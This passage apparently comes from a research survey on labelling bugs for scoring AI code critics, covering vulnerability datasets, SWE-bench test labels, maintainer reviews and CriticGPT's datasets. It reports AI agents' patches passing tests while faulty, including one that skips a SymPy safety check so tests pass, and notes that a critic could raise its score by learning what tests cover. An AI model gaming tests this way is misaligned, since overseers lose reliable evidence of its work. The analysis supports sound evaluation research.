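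PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions, while DiverseVul alone had 18,945. Some of the difference comes from removing duplicates, but the rules also remove many flaws that took coordinated changes in several functions to repair. *Data and Context Matter* (Safdar, Mateen and colleagues, 2025) criticises this as selection bias. This matters for scoring critics because a flaw that spans several functions is probably harder to notice than one in a single place. Filtering for clean labels could therefore raise a critic's recall by removing hard bugs.

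Detectors scored far lower on PrimeVul than on BigVul. StarCoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.3% on BigVul and 3.1% on PrimeVul. Bad labels don't account for the whole drop. The 3.1% is for a model trained on BigVul, and training on PrimeVul raised it to 18.1%. Ding and colleagues also removed duplicates, since 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions also appeared in its training data, and they tested only on code newer than the training code. Vulnerable functions make up 3% of PrimeVul and 6% of BigVul, and a lower share tends to reduce F1 even for an equally good detector.

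### Whether a function can be faulty by itself

Better labelling can't help when a function's safety depends on the code around it, and Risse and colleagues measured how common this is. One function in their sample, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite, crashes if a number called `num_splits` is zero. This is a flaw only if some caller allows `num_splits` to be zero.

They had confirmed 151 functions as vulnerable, but a reader could not establish the flaw in any of them from the function alone. They then took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable, and succeeded for 82.

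Detectors had nonetheless scored well on such data. Risse and colleagues trained a simple model using only how often each word occurred in a function. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul, where the best published detector had 0.96, so a detector can match most of the labels there without any understanding of the code. Not every dataset is this easy to exploit. On DiverseVul, the simple model reached only 0.11, against 0.48 for the best published detector.

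Reviewing a whole change, as in CRBugBench, answers much of this objection. The critic has the repository and can look up where a function is called and with what values. It also has to describe the fault, which a model that counts words can't do. The label no longer depends on which function was to blame, so in the receipts example, a critic that placed the fault in either `get_receipt` or `receipt_page` would have found the bug. Unrelated edits are still a problem, because SZZ would also look up the old line of `add_tax` and might pick the wrong change for review.

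A critic with access to the repository may still use it poorly. According to Yang and colleagues, 46.1% of the public bugs in CRBugBench are visible in the diff itself. Finding the rest requires knowing the project, reading other files or running the program. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for the visible bugs, after adjustment for other features of the task. In the company's private code, 22.8% of bugs were visible in the diff, and critics did up to 25.5% worse there. The difference in visibility explained about a fifth of that gap.

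Some of the necessary context may be missing from the repository too. Whether zero is a legitimate value for `num_splits` might depend on an unwritten agreement. Yang and colleagues' manual check rejected bugs that a reviewer could not have detected from the available context, so in CRBugBench the objection applies mainly to some of the small share of invalid tasks. In the function-level datasets, it applied to every vulnerable function that Risse and colleagues confirmed.

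### Noise in review comments

Half of CRBugBench's public bugs come from comments that reviewers made before the merge. Such comments are also noisy, because a reviewer may ask a question, thank the author or refer to a conversation elsewhere instead of pointing out a bug. *Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) reports that many vague or non-actionable comments remain in public datasets even after cleaning.

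Estimates of how many review comments are flawed depend heavily on the standard. *Code Review Automation*, a 2024 study of models trained on such comments, found noise in about 25% of the examples it inspected. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) reports that 172 of 270 comments (64%) were valid in an earlier hand-labelled set, and 199 of 383 (52%) in its own. *DeepCRCEval* (2024) used a much stricter standard and found that only 3% of the comments in one dataset and 8% in another would make ideal references for scoring a model.

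These results can all be right, because a comment like "Could you rename this?" is valid but useless as a reference bug. For scoring bug detection, the strict standard is closer to what an evaluator needs. Missing context is also a problem. *DeepCRCEval* found that about half of the comments (45% and 54% in the two datasets) relied on code outside the function or fragment that the model would see, so a critic given only the fragment can't fairly be expected to make the same points.

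### What wrong labels do to a score

Croft and colleagues measured how much correcting the labels changes a score. They trained a detector called LineVul on each dataset and tested it on the 70 functions they had checked, first with the original labels and then with their corrected ones. Correcting the labels lowered precision by 29% on Devign, 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A.

All the functions in this test had originally been labelled vulnerable, so LineVul couldn't raise a false alarm and its precision started at 100%. Correcting the labels lowered it to about 71%, 50% and 20%. Flagging functions at random would on average have scored 80%, 54% and 29%, the shares of labels that were correct. LineVul was therefore no better than chance at separating the real flaws from the wrong labels, possibly because it was trained on labels of the same poor quality.

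Other detectors' scores fall less. When Zhang and Chen switched to corrected labels without retraining, F1 fell for all five detectors they tested, by 0.04 to 0.27 on BigVul and by 0.05 to 0.09 on DiverseVul.

Recall, however, hardly changed in Croft and colleagues' test. They explain that the number of missed flaws stayed the same because they had corrected errors only among functions labelled vulnerable. This isn't quite right, because a function that LineVul passed as safe stops being a miss once its label changes to safe. A better explanation is that LineVul flagged wrongly labelled functions at about the same rate as correctly labelled ones, so removing the wrong ones barely changed the overall rate.

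A short formula makes this precise. Let *e* be the share of bad labels, *R* the recall on good labels, and *q* the chance that the critic or detector gets credit on a bad one. A share 1 − *e* of the tasks then contributes recall *R*, and the remaining share *e* contributes *q*:

observed recall = (1 − e) × R + e × q

Solving for the recall on good labels gives:

R = (observed recall − e × q) ÷ (1 − e)

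If *q* equals *R*, the bad labels don't change observed recall, which is roughly what happened with LineVul. A code critic, however, has to describe the bug. If the reference bug isn't in the code under review, a good critic will rarely describe it, so *q* is close to zero and nearly every bad label counts as a miss.

For example, Claude Opus 5 has a recall of 71.9% on CRBugBench, where 92.5% of the inspected bugs were valid. With *q* = 0, its recall on valid bugs would be 0.719 ÷ 0.925, or about 77.7%. The share of valid bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 80.1% to 97.4%, which puts the corrected recall between 73.8% and 89.8%. If Yang and colleagues had checked 400 bugs instead of 40 and again found 92.5% valid, the range for corrected recall would narrow to about 76% to 80%.

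With 7.5% bad labels and *q* = 0, a perfect critic would score only 92.5%. Bad labels would account for more than a quarter of Opus 5's apparent misses (7.5 of 28.1 percentage points), and for half the misses of a future critic that scored 85%. The older datasets have too many bad labels to be used for scoring critics. If only 60% of the labels in DiverseVul are correct, a critic that found every real flaw and matched none of the false ones would score 60%.

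The label errors may also be unevenly spread. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught before the merge but only 64.2% of those that surfaced later, which Yang and colleagues had to trace with SZZ. If all the bad labels were in the traced half, 15% of the labels in that half would be bad, and corrected recall there would be 75.5%. Label error would then account for most of the apparent difference in recall between the two kinds of bug.

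Assuming *q* = 0 gives the highest possible corrected recall, but the assumption is too generous for some bad labels. A reviewer may have objected to something harmless, and a critic that makes the same mistaken objection gets credit for it. If Opus 5 got credit this way on 30% of the bad labels, its corrected recall would be 75.3% instead of 77.7%.

Label errors can reverse the order of two critics when *q* differs between them. Suppose a cautious critic finds 75% of the valid bugs and never matches a bad label, while a fussier one finds 72% and matches half of the bad labels. If 7.5% of the labels are bad, the cautious critic scores 69.4% and the fussier one 70.4%. To settle a comparison this close, an evaluator can check the labels on only the tasks where one critic got credit and the other didn't, since no other tasks affect the order.

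## Using failing tests to label patches written by AI agents

Benchmarks for coding agents produce labelled code as a by-product. In SWE-bench Verified, the label comes from hidden tests that decide whether an agent's patch has resolved a GitHub issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of these tests. The first group fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second should pass both before and after the patch, so it catches damage to features that already worked. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

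Agents' mistakes are plentiful, and finding them doesn't require tracing a project's history. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks in ten programming languages. Of these, 27,749 passed the official tests and 54,830 failed, an average of about 45 passes and 89 failures per task. The collection is meant for evaluating tests that agents write, but an evaluator could also use the patches to score a critic. Because each task has many attempts, the evaluator could compare the critic's judgments of good and bad solutions to the same problem, which bug-fix history rarely allows.

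The simplest way to use the labels is to show the critic a patch and ask whether it will pass. The evaluator can also show the critic one passing and one failing patch and ask which is correct, or ask for a critique that explains why a patch fails. Only the critique task needs more than the label.

Human reviewers can also take the paired test with a critique to help them. In the 2024 CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues asked paid reviewers to choose between a passing and a failing solution to competition programming problems, and critiques did not significantly help them. This is weak evidence about the critic's recall because the choice also depends on the reviewer. A correct critique may fail to convince the reviewer, and a reviewer who can already tell which solution passes doesn't need one. A correct choice also doesn't show that the critique described the actual bug.

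### What a test verdict leaves out

A test verdict is easy to obtain, and anyone can reproduce it. Unlike old bug fixes, tests can also label the mistakes that current agents make, since an evaluator can run this month's model on the tasks and have new failures the next day.

However, the verdict contains very little information about the bug. Suppose an agent has to fix the shipping charge in the invented online shop, and a hidden test places an order for exactly 50 dollars. The log shows that the test expected 0 and got 5. A reader can't tell from this whether the agent wrote the wrong comparison, edited a function that the checkout never calls, or repaired the charge and then broke it again further down.

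The number of failed tests doesn't measure how many bugs a patch has or how severe they are. One misspelled name can make every test in a file fail, while a patch with three separate bugs may fail only one test. A misplaced comma in a printed message and a bug that loses a customer's order both count as failures.

The developer's fix helps explain a failure, but it doesn't necessarily show where the agent went wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which differed textually from the developer's patch. Some of those 45 changed a different part of the program. A critic may therefore be right even when it points to code the developer didn't change.

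To turn a failure into a reference bug, someone has to find and describe its cause. A good way to check the description is to repair only the described fault in the agent's patch and rerun the tests. If they pass, the description accounts for all the test failures, and the repaired patch can be paired with the original as its fixed version. If any still fail, the patch has at least one more bug.

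### A faulty patch that passes

Tests can also accept a faulty patch. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, describe an issue in Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. One of its functions fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, and the issue asked for it to cope with missing data. A correct solution leaves out any row in which either value is missing. The patch from IBM's agent did the following instead:

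```
remove the missing values from x
remove the missing values from y
if x and y now have different lengths, stop with an error
```

The original test covered only data in which both values were missing. The two lists shrink by the same amount in that case, so the patch passes. Yu, Zhu and colleagues added a test in which only *x* has missing values. This leaves the lists with different lengths, and the function stops with an error, even though the issue was about handling such data.

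The code also has a worse fault, which the added test doesn't reach. Consider these four rows:

| Row | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | missing | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | missing |

After the removal, *x* contains 1, 3 and 4, and *y* contains 10, 20 and 30. The lengths match, so there is no error, but 3 is now paired with 20 and 4 with 30. The function would draw a plausible curve through points that aren't in the data. The original test labels this patch correct, and the stronger test labels it faulty only because of the less serious of its two faults.

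A patch can also pass by disabling a safeguard. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes an issue in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but when automatic evaluation was off, it rejected ordinary points too. The agent CodeStory changed the code to skip the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points then worked and the hidden tests passed, but SymPy also accepted imaginary points in that mode. A careful critic would object that the patch skips the check instead of fixing it, but this objection would count as a false alarm because the patch passed the tests.

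### How many passing patches are faulty

*SWE-Bench+* (2024) hand-checked patches from only one agent and found that some of those that passed the tests were wrong. Three later studies tried to measure the problem more widely, and their percentages have different denominators.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were too weak. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original ones. They also found 23 tasks with weak tests in SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks that partly overlaps with Verified, where the new tests rejected 170 of 599 patches. These rejection rates are only for tasks known to have weak tests, so they can't be applied to either benchmark as a whole.

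Wang and colleagues examined all 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's grader runs only the test files that the developer changed in the original pull request. When they also ran each project's other tests, 68 patches failed. They then built PatchDiff, which searches for inputs on which the agent's patch and the developer's patch behave differently. It found such inputs for 260 patches.

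A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily a bug, so they inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51. In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure, because the figure contained a link to its window. The agent's patch left that link empty when the figure was reloaded, while the developer's patch kept it working. It was unclear from the issue which behaviour the user needed.

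Wang and colleagues estimate from this sample that 11% of the passing patches are wrong, counting all the undecided patches as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively for gaps in the tests. Their system first writes tests for the parts of the program that depend on the developer's fix. It then produces plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes further tests to reject them. They ran the strengthened tests on every passing patch from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified.

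| Check | Passing patches examined | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues' added tests, 26 weak tasks in Verified | 584 | 92 (16%) |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues' added tests, 23 weak tasks in Lite | 599 | 170 (28%) |
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues' added tests, all 500 Verified tasks, top 30 agents | 11,041 | 105 (1%) |
| All the project's own tests, three agents | 877 | 68 (7.8%) |
| Different behaviour from the developer's patch, three agents | 877 | 260 (29.6%) |
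| Yu, Cao and colleagues' added tests, all 500 Verified tasks, top 30 agents | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The third and last rows cover the same patches, but their rejection counts differ by a factor of about 20. The low count therefore reflects the added tests more than the patches.

The high figure is also uncertain. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected the added tests for all 500 tasks and found that in 53 of them, some tests required details specific to the developer's patch. They corrected those tests and kept the tasks. Dropping those tasks instead would leave 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of all passing patches. Nearly a quarter of the rejections therefore come from tasks whose added tests were initially too strict. A reasonable working estimate is that between a tenth and a fifth of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are faulty, or more if many of the undecided cases are bugs.

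Many of these bugs should be useful for scoring critics. Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error and found 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes and only one off-by-one error. Off-by-one errors are easy to produce with a mutation operator, but it is much harder to produce a realistic incomplete fix, in which the agent handles the main case and misses the others.

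### Correct patches that fail

The opposite error occurs when a test requires something that the issue doesn't specify. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of them, the tests required one particular implementation. One issue was a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show declared data types in its diagrams. The developer happened to put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. A patch that solves the issue without a function of that name fails before any test checks a diagram.

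In another 26 tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description never mentioned. A SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark gives the agent only one of these issues but uses the tests for all three. Agents often fixed that issue and failed the tests for the other two. If a critic sees the same description and approves such a patch, its approval is scored as a missed bug.

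The 59.4% applies to a selection of hard tasks. Across all 500 tasks, the audit establishes only that at least 16.4% are flawed. But failures are concentrated on hard tasks, so the share of failing patches that come from flawed tasks can be much higher, especially for a strong agent. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, apparently with help from details it remembered from training. A model with the same advantage that passed 80% of the benchmark would fail 100 tasks. If those 31 tasks are all among the 82 flawed ones, and the model failed the other 51, flawed tasks would account for about half of its failures. Some of those patches may also contain real bugs, but failing the tests is no longer good evidence of them.

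Weaker agents also fail many sound tasks, so a larger share of their failing labels should be right. But the mistakes of strong agents are the most worth studying, so an evaluator has to trade label accuracy against the value of the mistakes.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers look at 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. With so few cases, the true share of such issues could plausibly be as high as 19%. METR also didn't select for hard tasks, whereas OpenAI did.

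A newer benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that let incomplete solutions pass. Human reviewers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated review did so in only 4.1%. This suggests that automated review is worse at detecting missing tests than unfair ones.

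### Why stricter tests don't settle the matter

The obvious remedy for weak tests is to add more of them, but an added test can be wrong too. Lu, Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off. They asked coding agents to write tests for each issue and ran the tests on the patches they had collected:

| Model that wrote the tests | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
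| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol was best at rejecting incorrect patches, but it rejected, or gave no usable verdict on, half of the correct ones. It still scored highest on the strictest measure, the share of tasks for which the tests reproduced the issue and gave the right verdict on every collected patch. Its score was 9.2%.

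Suppose an evaluator uses tests of this quality to recheck 100 passing patches, of which 20 are faulty. The tests would reject about 18 of the faulty patches, but also about 40 of the 80 good ones, so fewer than a third of the rejected patches would be faulty. The true share may be even lower, because the 88.6% detection rate was measured on patches that already fail the official tests, and faulty patches that pass those tests are probably harder to catch.

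Lu, Wang and colleagues took their labels from the official tests, so strictly speaking the table shows only agreement with those tests. One of their cases concerns the web server Caddy, which failed to start if a setting listed more than one network address. GPT-5.6-sol's test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error if the setting was empty, which the official tests do not require. The issue mentions neither the order nor an empty setting, so no one could tell from the issue alone which tests were right. To limit this problem, Lu, Wang and colleagues had first used a language model and then a manual review to remove tasks whose official tests were weak or implementation-specific.

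The leading example in Yu, Cao and colleagues' paper is open to a similar doubt. It comes from an issue in the web framework Django about a new way of passing the database password to another program. The developer's patch converts the password to text first. The 25 agent patches that omit this step passed the original test, but all fail an added test that uses passwords that aren't text, such as numbers. The conversion is sensible because the other program accepts only text. But the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a reviewer could reasonably call the omission either a bug or a missing convenience.

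### What these errors do to a critic's score

When the tests pass a faulty patch, a critic's correct objection to it counts as a false alarm. If 20 of 100 patches labelled correct are faulty, a perfect critic objects to exactly those 20 and gets a false-alarm rate of 20%, while a critic that approves everything gets 0%.

The penalty also grows as critics improve. Let *w* be the share of passing patches that are faulty, *f* the chance that the critic objects to a correct patch, and *d* the chance that it objects to a faulty patch that passed. Then:

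observed false-alarm rate = (1 − w) × f + w × d

If *w* is 20%, a strong critic that objects to 5% of correct patches and 70% of faulty ones has an observed rate of 18% (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7). A weaker critic that objects to 10% of correct patches and 30% of faulty ones has an observed rate of 14%. The weaker critic appears to raise fewer false alarms, even though it objects to correct patches twice as often.

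The effect on precision depends on the share of patches that pass. The 30 agents in Yu, Cao and colleagues' study made up to 15,000 attempts at the 500 tasks, of which 11,041 passed and up to 3,959 failed. If all the failing patches are faulty and the 2,184 later rejections were right, a perfect critic would object to 6,143 patches and get credit for 3,959, an apparent precision of 64%. If the evaluator instead picked equal numbers of passing and failing patches from the same collection, apparent precision would be about 83% with the same critic and equally good tests.

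Wrong rejections lower recall instead, just as wrong labels from bug fixes do. The reference description for the Pylint task would have to give the missing function `get_annotation` as the bug, but a reviewer who sees only the issue and the patch has no reason to expect that function.

If developers also trained a critic on the labels, they would reward it for approving the SymPy patch that switches off a safety check and for inventing objections to working solutions. The critic could raise its score by learning what the project's tests usually cover, without getting any better at finding bugs.

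### Whether a maintainer would accept the patch

Project maintainers can notice faults that the tests miss, so their judgement is another possible label. METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 agent patches, 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between 2024 and 2025. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

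METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68% to adjust for this. The agents' adjusted acceptance rate was still on average 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches.

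The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and one category was code quality, which includes verbose code and departures from the project's conventions. Only the patches that failed to solve the issue or broke other code are clear candidates for reference bugs, so the rejections don't show that half of the passing patches contain bugs. The agents also had a single attempt, whereas a human author can usually respond to a review and try again, and newer models may do better.

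Maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had accepted, which is a reason to be cautious about using merge decisions as labels at all. A critic that predicted these decisions perfectly would have learned something about the maintainers' taste as well as about bugs. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because the maintainers reviewed old versions of the code without the usual automatic checks.

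Cognition, a company that sells coding agents, built a benchmark around maintainers' standards (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, and each task has a list of conditions that would block a merge. The conditions cover style, scope and the quality of the agent's own tests, as well as correctness.

In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning, then printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but the patch fails because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A maintainer has good reason to object, but the program works correctly. An evaluator who wants to measure bug detection would need to separate the conditions on behaviour from the rest.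 Cognition keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily build a set of behavioural conditions from them.

### Checks to run before trusting a label

An evaluator can find many bad labels without repeating a full audit:

1. Run the tests several times on the original code and on the developer's fix. The relevant tests should fail on the original and pass on the fix every time. Wang and colleagues used 20 runs to discard flaky tests, whose results vary by chance.
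2. Check that the grader reads the test log correctly. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-bench's log reader confused test names with other text. Correcting it changed the recorded list of tests in 54% of the Verified tasks and exposed 79 patches that had been wrongly passed.
3. Run the project's whole test suite, leaving out tests that only check formatting. This alone caught 7.8% of the passing patches in Wang and colleagues' study.
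4. Compare each failed test with the issue. If the issue doesn't ask for the behaviour, or the test fails because a particular name is missing, the patch should not carry a bug label.
5. Try the tests on a deliberately wrong solution and on a valid one that differs from the developer's. FrontierCode's task authors do both. If the wrong solution passes or the valid one fails, the tests need repair.
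6. Look for inputs on which a passing patch behaves differently from the developer's fix, and have a person compare the difference with the issue. If the issue doesn't settle the matter, mark the patch undecided and leave it out of the score.

The last check takes the most labour, so an evaluator may run it only on patches where the critic disagrees with the label. Corrections can then only raise the critic's score, because nobody looks at the cases where the critic and the tests made the same mistake. In the Seaborn example, a critic that approved the patch would still be scored as correct. The same reviewers should also check a random sample of the cases where the critic and the label agree, without seeing the critic's verdict.

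Wu and colleagues recommend that evaluators record where each test came from, what the agent could see of it, which behaviour it covers, who or what decided the expected result, how the test was run, and how any disputed label was settled. The source of the expected result is especially important if a language model wrote the tests. If the same model also wrote the patch, it may have misread the issue in the same way both times, so the incorrect patch would pass the test.

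## Labelling flaws in real model outputs after the fact

When a model's output has no later fix or test, an evaluator can ask people to record its faults and check critiques against those records.

Suppose the owner of the invented shop asks a chatbot for a function that applies discount codes, and the function lets a customer enter the same code twice for a double discount. A rater who gives this answer a low score has labelled it as faulty. But a critique might object only to a variable name, and an evaluator can't tell from the score whether the rater had the same fault in mind. The evaluator needs a written description of the fault, such as "A customer can use the same code more than once." A category is too vague, because many different bugs could fit it. METR's maintainers, for example, sorted their objections to agents' patches under headings such as failure of the core functionality.

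The evaluator also has to choose which outputs to label. A random sample shows how common faults are and includes sound code for measuring false alarms, but the labellers will spend much of their time on outputs with nothing wrong. Labelling only outputs that already have a bad rating takes less time, but it leaves out every faulty output whose faults the first rater missed. The labellers can be paid reviewers, a project's maintainers, or the developer who submitted the change. Paid reviewers are the easiest to find but usually know the code least. Labellers who can read a critic's output may notice more bugs, but their list will favour the bugs that this critic can find.

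### The Human Detected Bugs set

This design goes back to the 2024 CriticGPT study. McAleese and colleagues started with answers from the process in which paid raters scored ChatGPT's outputs for training. They kept answers that were at least half Python by line count and took the largest block of code from each. They then selected those where the original rater had given a low score, pointed out a clear issue and described it well. They called the result Human Detected Bugs.

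Paid reviewers then wrote critiques of the same code. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Other reviewers from the same pool compared the critiques four at a time. They could see the original bug description but not who or what had written each critique.

The reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one in 62.8% of comparisons, with a plausible range of about 58% to 67% given sampling error. They preferred human critiques written with CriticGPT's help to unaided ones 60.4% of the time.

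The 63% preference for CriticGPT's critiques reflects reviewers' judgments of overall quality, which includes accuracy and brevity as well as the bugs found, so it is not a measure of recall. CriticGPT's critiques contained many more quibbles and invented bugs than the human ones, so their advantage must have come from elsewhere, most likely from coverage. Reviewers rated them as more comprehensive, meaning that the critiques left out fewer clear and severe problems. This rating is closer to recall, but it depends on the reviewer knowing what the severe problems are.

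Coverage also depended on how much CriticGPT wrote. The full system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose among them with a formula that rewarded length. Raising the reward for length made critiques more comprehensive but also added false claims. Without this search step, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive on Human Detected Bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, partly because its training had made it more cautious. A comparison of two critics on such a set should therefore report false claims as well as coverage.

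### A bug has to be noticed first

In McAleese and colleagues' study, people caught the detected bugs more easily than the planted ones, writing comprehensive critiques of them more often. The detected bugs were also rated less severe. This doesn't mean that natural bugs in general are easy or mild, because the set included only bugs that a rater had already noticed. In Mahmud's hardware study, where a simulator supplied the labels, the natural bugs were the harder ones.

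This selection can greatly affect a score. Suppose a model's outputs contain 500 obvious bugs and 500 subtle ones. Raters notice 80% of the obvious bugs and 20% of the subtle ones, and a critic finds 90% of the obvious bugs and 30% of the subtle ones.

| | Obvious | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Found by the critic | 450 | 150 | 600 (60%) |
| Bugs that raters noticed | 400 | 100 | 500 |
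| Found by the critic among these | 360 | 30 | 390 (78%) |

The critic's recall is really 60%, but the evaluator measures 78%. In general, if *h* is the chance that raters notice a given bug and *c* the chance that the critic finds it, then across all bugs:

known-bug recall = overall recall + covariance of *h* and *c* ÷ average *h*

The covariance is positive when the critic tends to find the same bugs as people. In the example it is 0.09 and the average *h* is 0.5, which gives the extra 18 percentage points. More raters per output would reduce this excess by raising *h* for the subtle bugs, but more outputs would not, because the mix of bugs would stay the same.

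If the critic is good at finding bugs that people overlook, the covariance can be negative, making the score too low. *PROBE* (2026) gives some reason to expect such differences, based on a comparison of bugs that coding agents found with bugs that maintainers had fixed. The agents reported relatively more local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, while the maintainers' fixes more often concerned incomplete handling of inputs and errors in a library's public interface. An agent scored only on bugs that people noticed could therefore get little credit for the faults it is best at finding.

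### Second looks at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also looked for faults that raters had missed. They ran CriticGPT, without the search step, on a large part of the ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless". When a critique claimed a problem, a reviewer re-examined the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that the first had called flawless.

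Some of the "flawless" answers clearly had flaws, since a critique's claims often convinced a second person. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had claimed a problem, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general, so the fourfold difference doesn't measure how much better people find flaws with critiques.

McAleese and colleagues don't give the share of answers that the critic flagged. If it flagged 250 out of 1,000, raters would have downgraded 24% of those, or 60 answers. Unaided raters checking all 1,000 would also have downgraded 60, at their rate of 6%, so the critic would have saved three quarters of the reviewing work without changing the number of downgrades. If it flagged 500, the critiques would have led to 120 downgrades, twice as many.

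The critique may also have swayed the reviewers. A confident description of a fault can make an acceptable answer look bad, and the paper warns that invented bugs could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise avoid. The reviewers did not simply defer to the critic, since about three quarters of its objections led to no substantial downgrade, but the experiment can't show which of the remaining 24% were real flaws and which were persuasive false alarms.

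A better test would give the same flagged answers to two randomly assigned groups of reviewers, one with the critique and one without. A third group could receive critiques that describe invented faults, to show how easily reviewers accept a false claim. Most of the relabelled answers had nothing to do with code, so the 24% is not an estimate for programs. A reviewer can often check a claimed bug by running the program, and in the discount example, entering the same discount code twice would be enough.

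### An earlier critic's findings as labels

At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues tested the company's later critic, the Codex reviewer, using comments that an earlier reviewing model had made on the company's code and that people had since verified.

The new reviewer, based on GPT-5.1-Codex, found a substantial share of these known issues even with little computation. Its recall was lower on code written by Codex than on human-written code, and it also fell faster on Codex's code when the reviewer had less computation. Extra computation mostly improved the reviewer's calibration and reduced its false alarms.

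A bug entered this set only if the earlier model found it and a person then agreed. Bugs that both models miss never enter the set, so the new reviewer isn't penalized for missing them. Its recall therefore partly measures how well it agrees with the earlier model. Recall on this set is useful for checking that a new version hasn't lost abilities the old one had, but it is weak evidence of the share of all bugs that the new version catches.

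The lower recall on Codex-written code has at least two possible explanations. The known bugs in that code may be harder to find, or more of the labels may be wrong. A developer who asked Codex for a change may know the code less well than one who wrote it, and so may more often confirm a mistaken finding. In that case, the new reviewer would be correct not to report some of the "known" issues.

In a talk on the project, Trębacz said that even the very experienced engineers OpenAI had hired for its evaluation struggled to judge comments on code they hadn't written. Trębacz had also more than once dismissed a Codex comment on Trębacz's own old code, then found after an hour's investigation that the comment was right. A labeller who had only a few minutes per finding would have marked those comments as false alarms.

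### Developers' reactions as labels

Partly for this reason, OpenAI also tracks what developers do with the comments. The Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. This signal takes almost no effort to collect, and it comes from someone with a stake in the code.

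To see how much a change reveals about a bug, let *p* be the share of comments that describe a real bug, *a* the chance that the author changes the code after such a comment, and *b* the chance of a change after any other comment. Then:

share of comments followed by a change = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55% of comments are about real bugs, and that authors change their code in response to 80% of those comments and 20% of the rest. Then 53% of all comments would lead to a change, the same share as on human-written code. About 83% of the comments that led to a change would be about real bugs (0.44 ÷ 0.53), but so would 23% of the ignored ones (0.11 ÷ 0.47). A change would therefore be fairly good evidence that a comment was about a real bug, while the lack of a change would be much weaker evidence that it was a false alarm.

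The 46% reaction rate on Codex-written code could mean that only 43% of the comments are about real bugs, or equally that the share is still 55% and authors act on 67% of the real bugs instead of 80%. We can't tell from the reaction rates whether the critic is less accurate or the authors are less attentive. Trębacz and colleagues take the figures as a sign that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests may differ.

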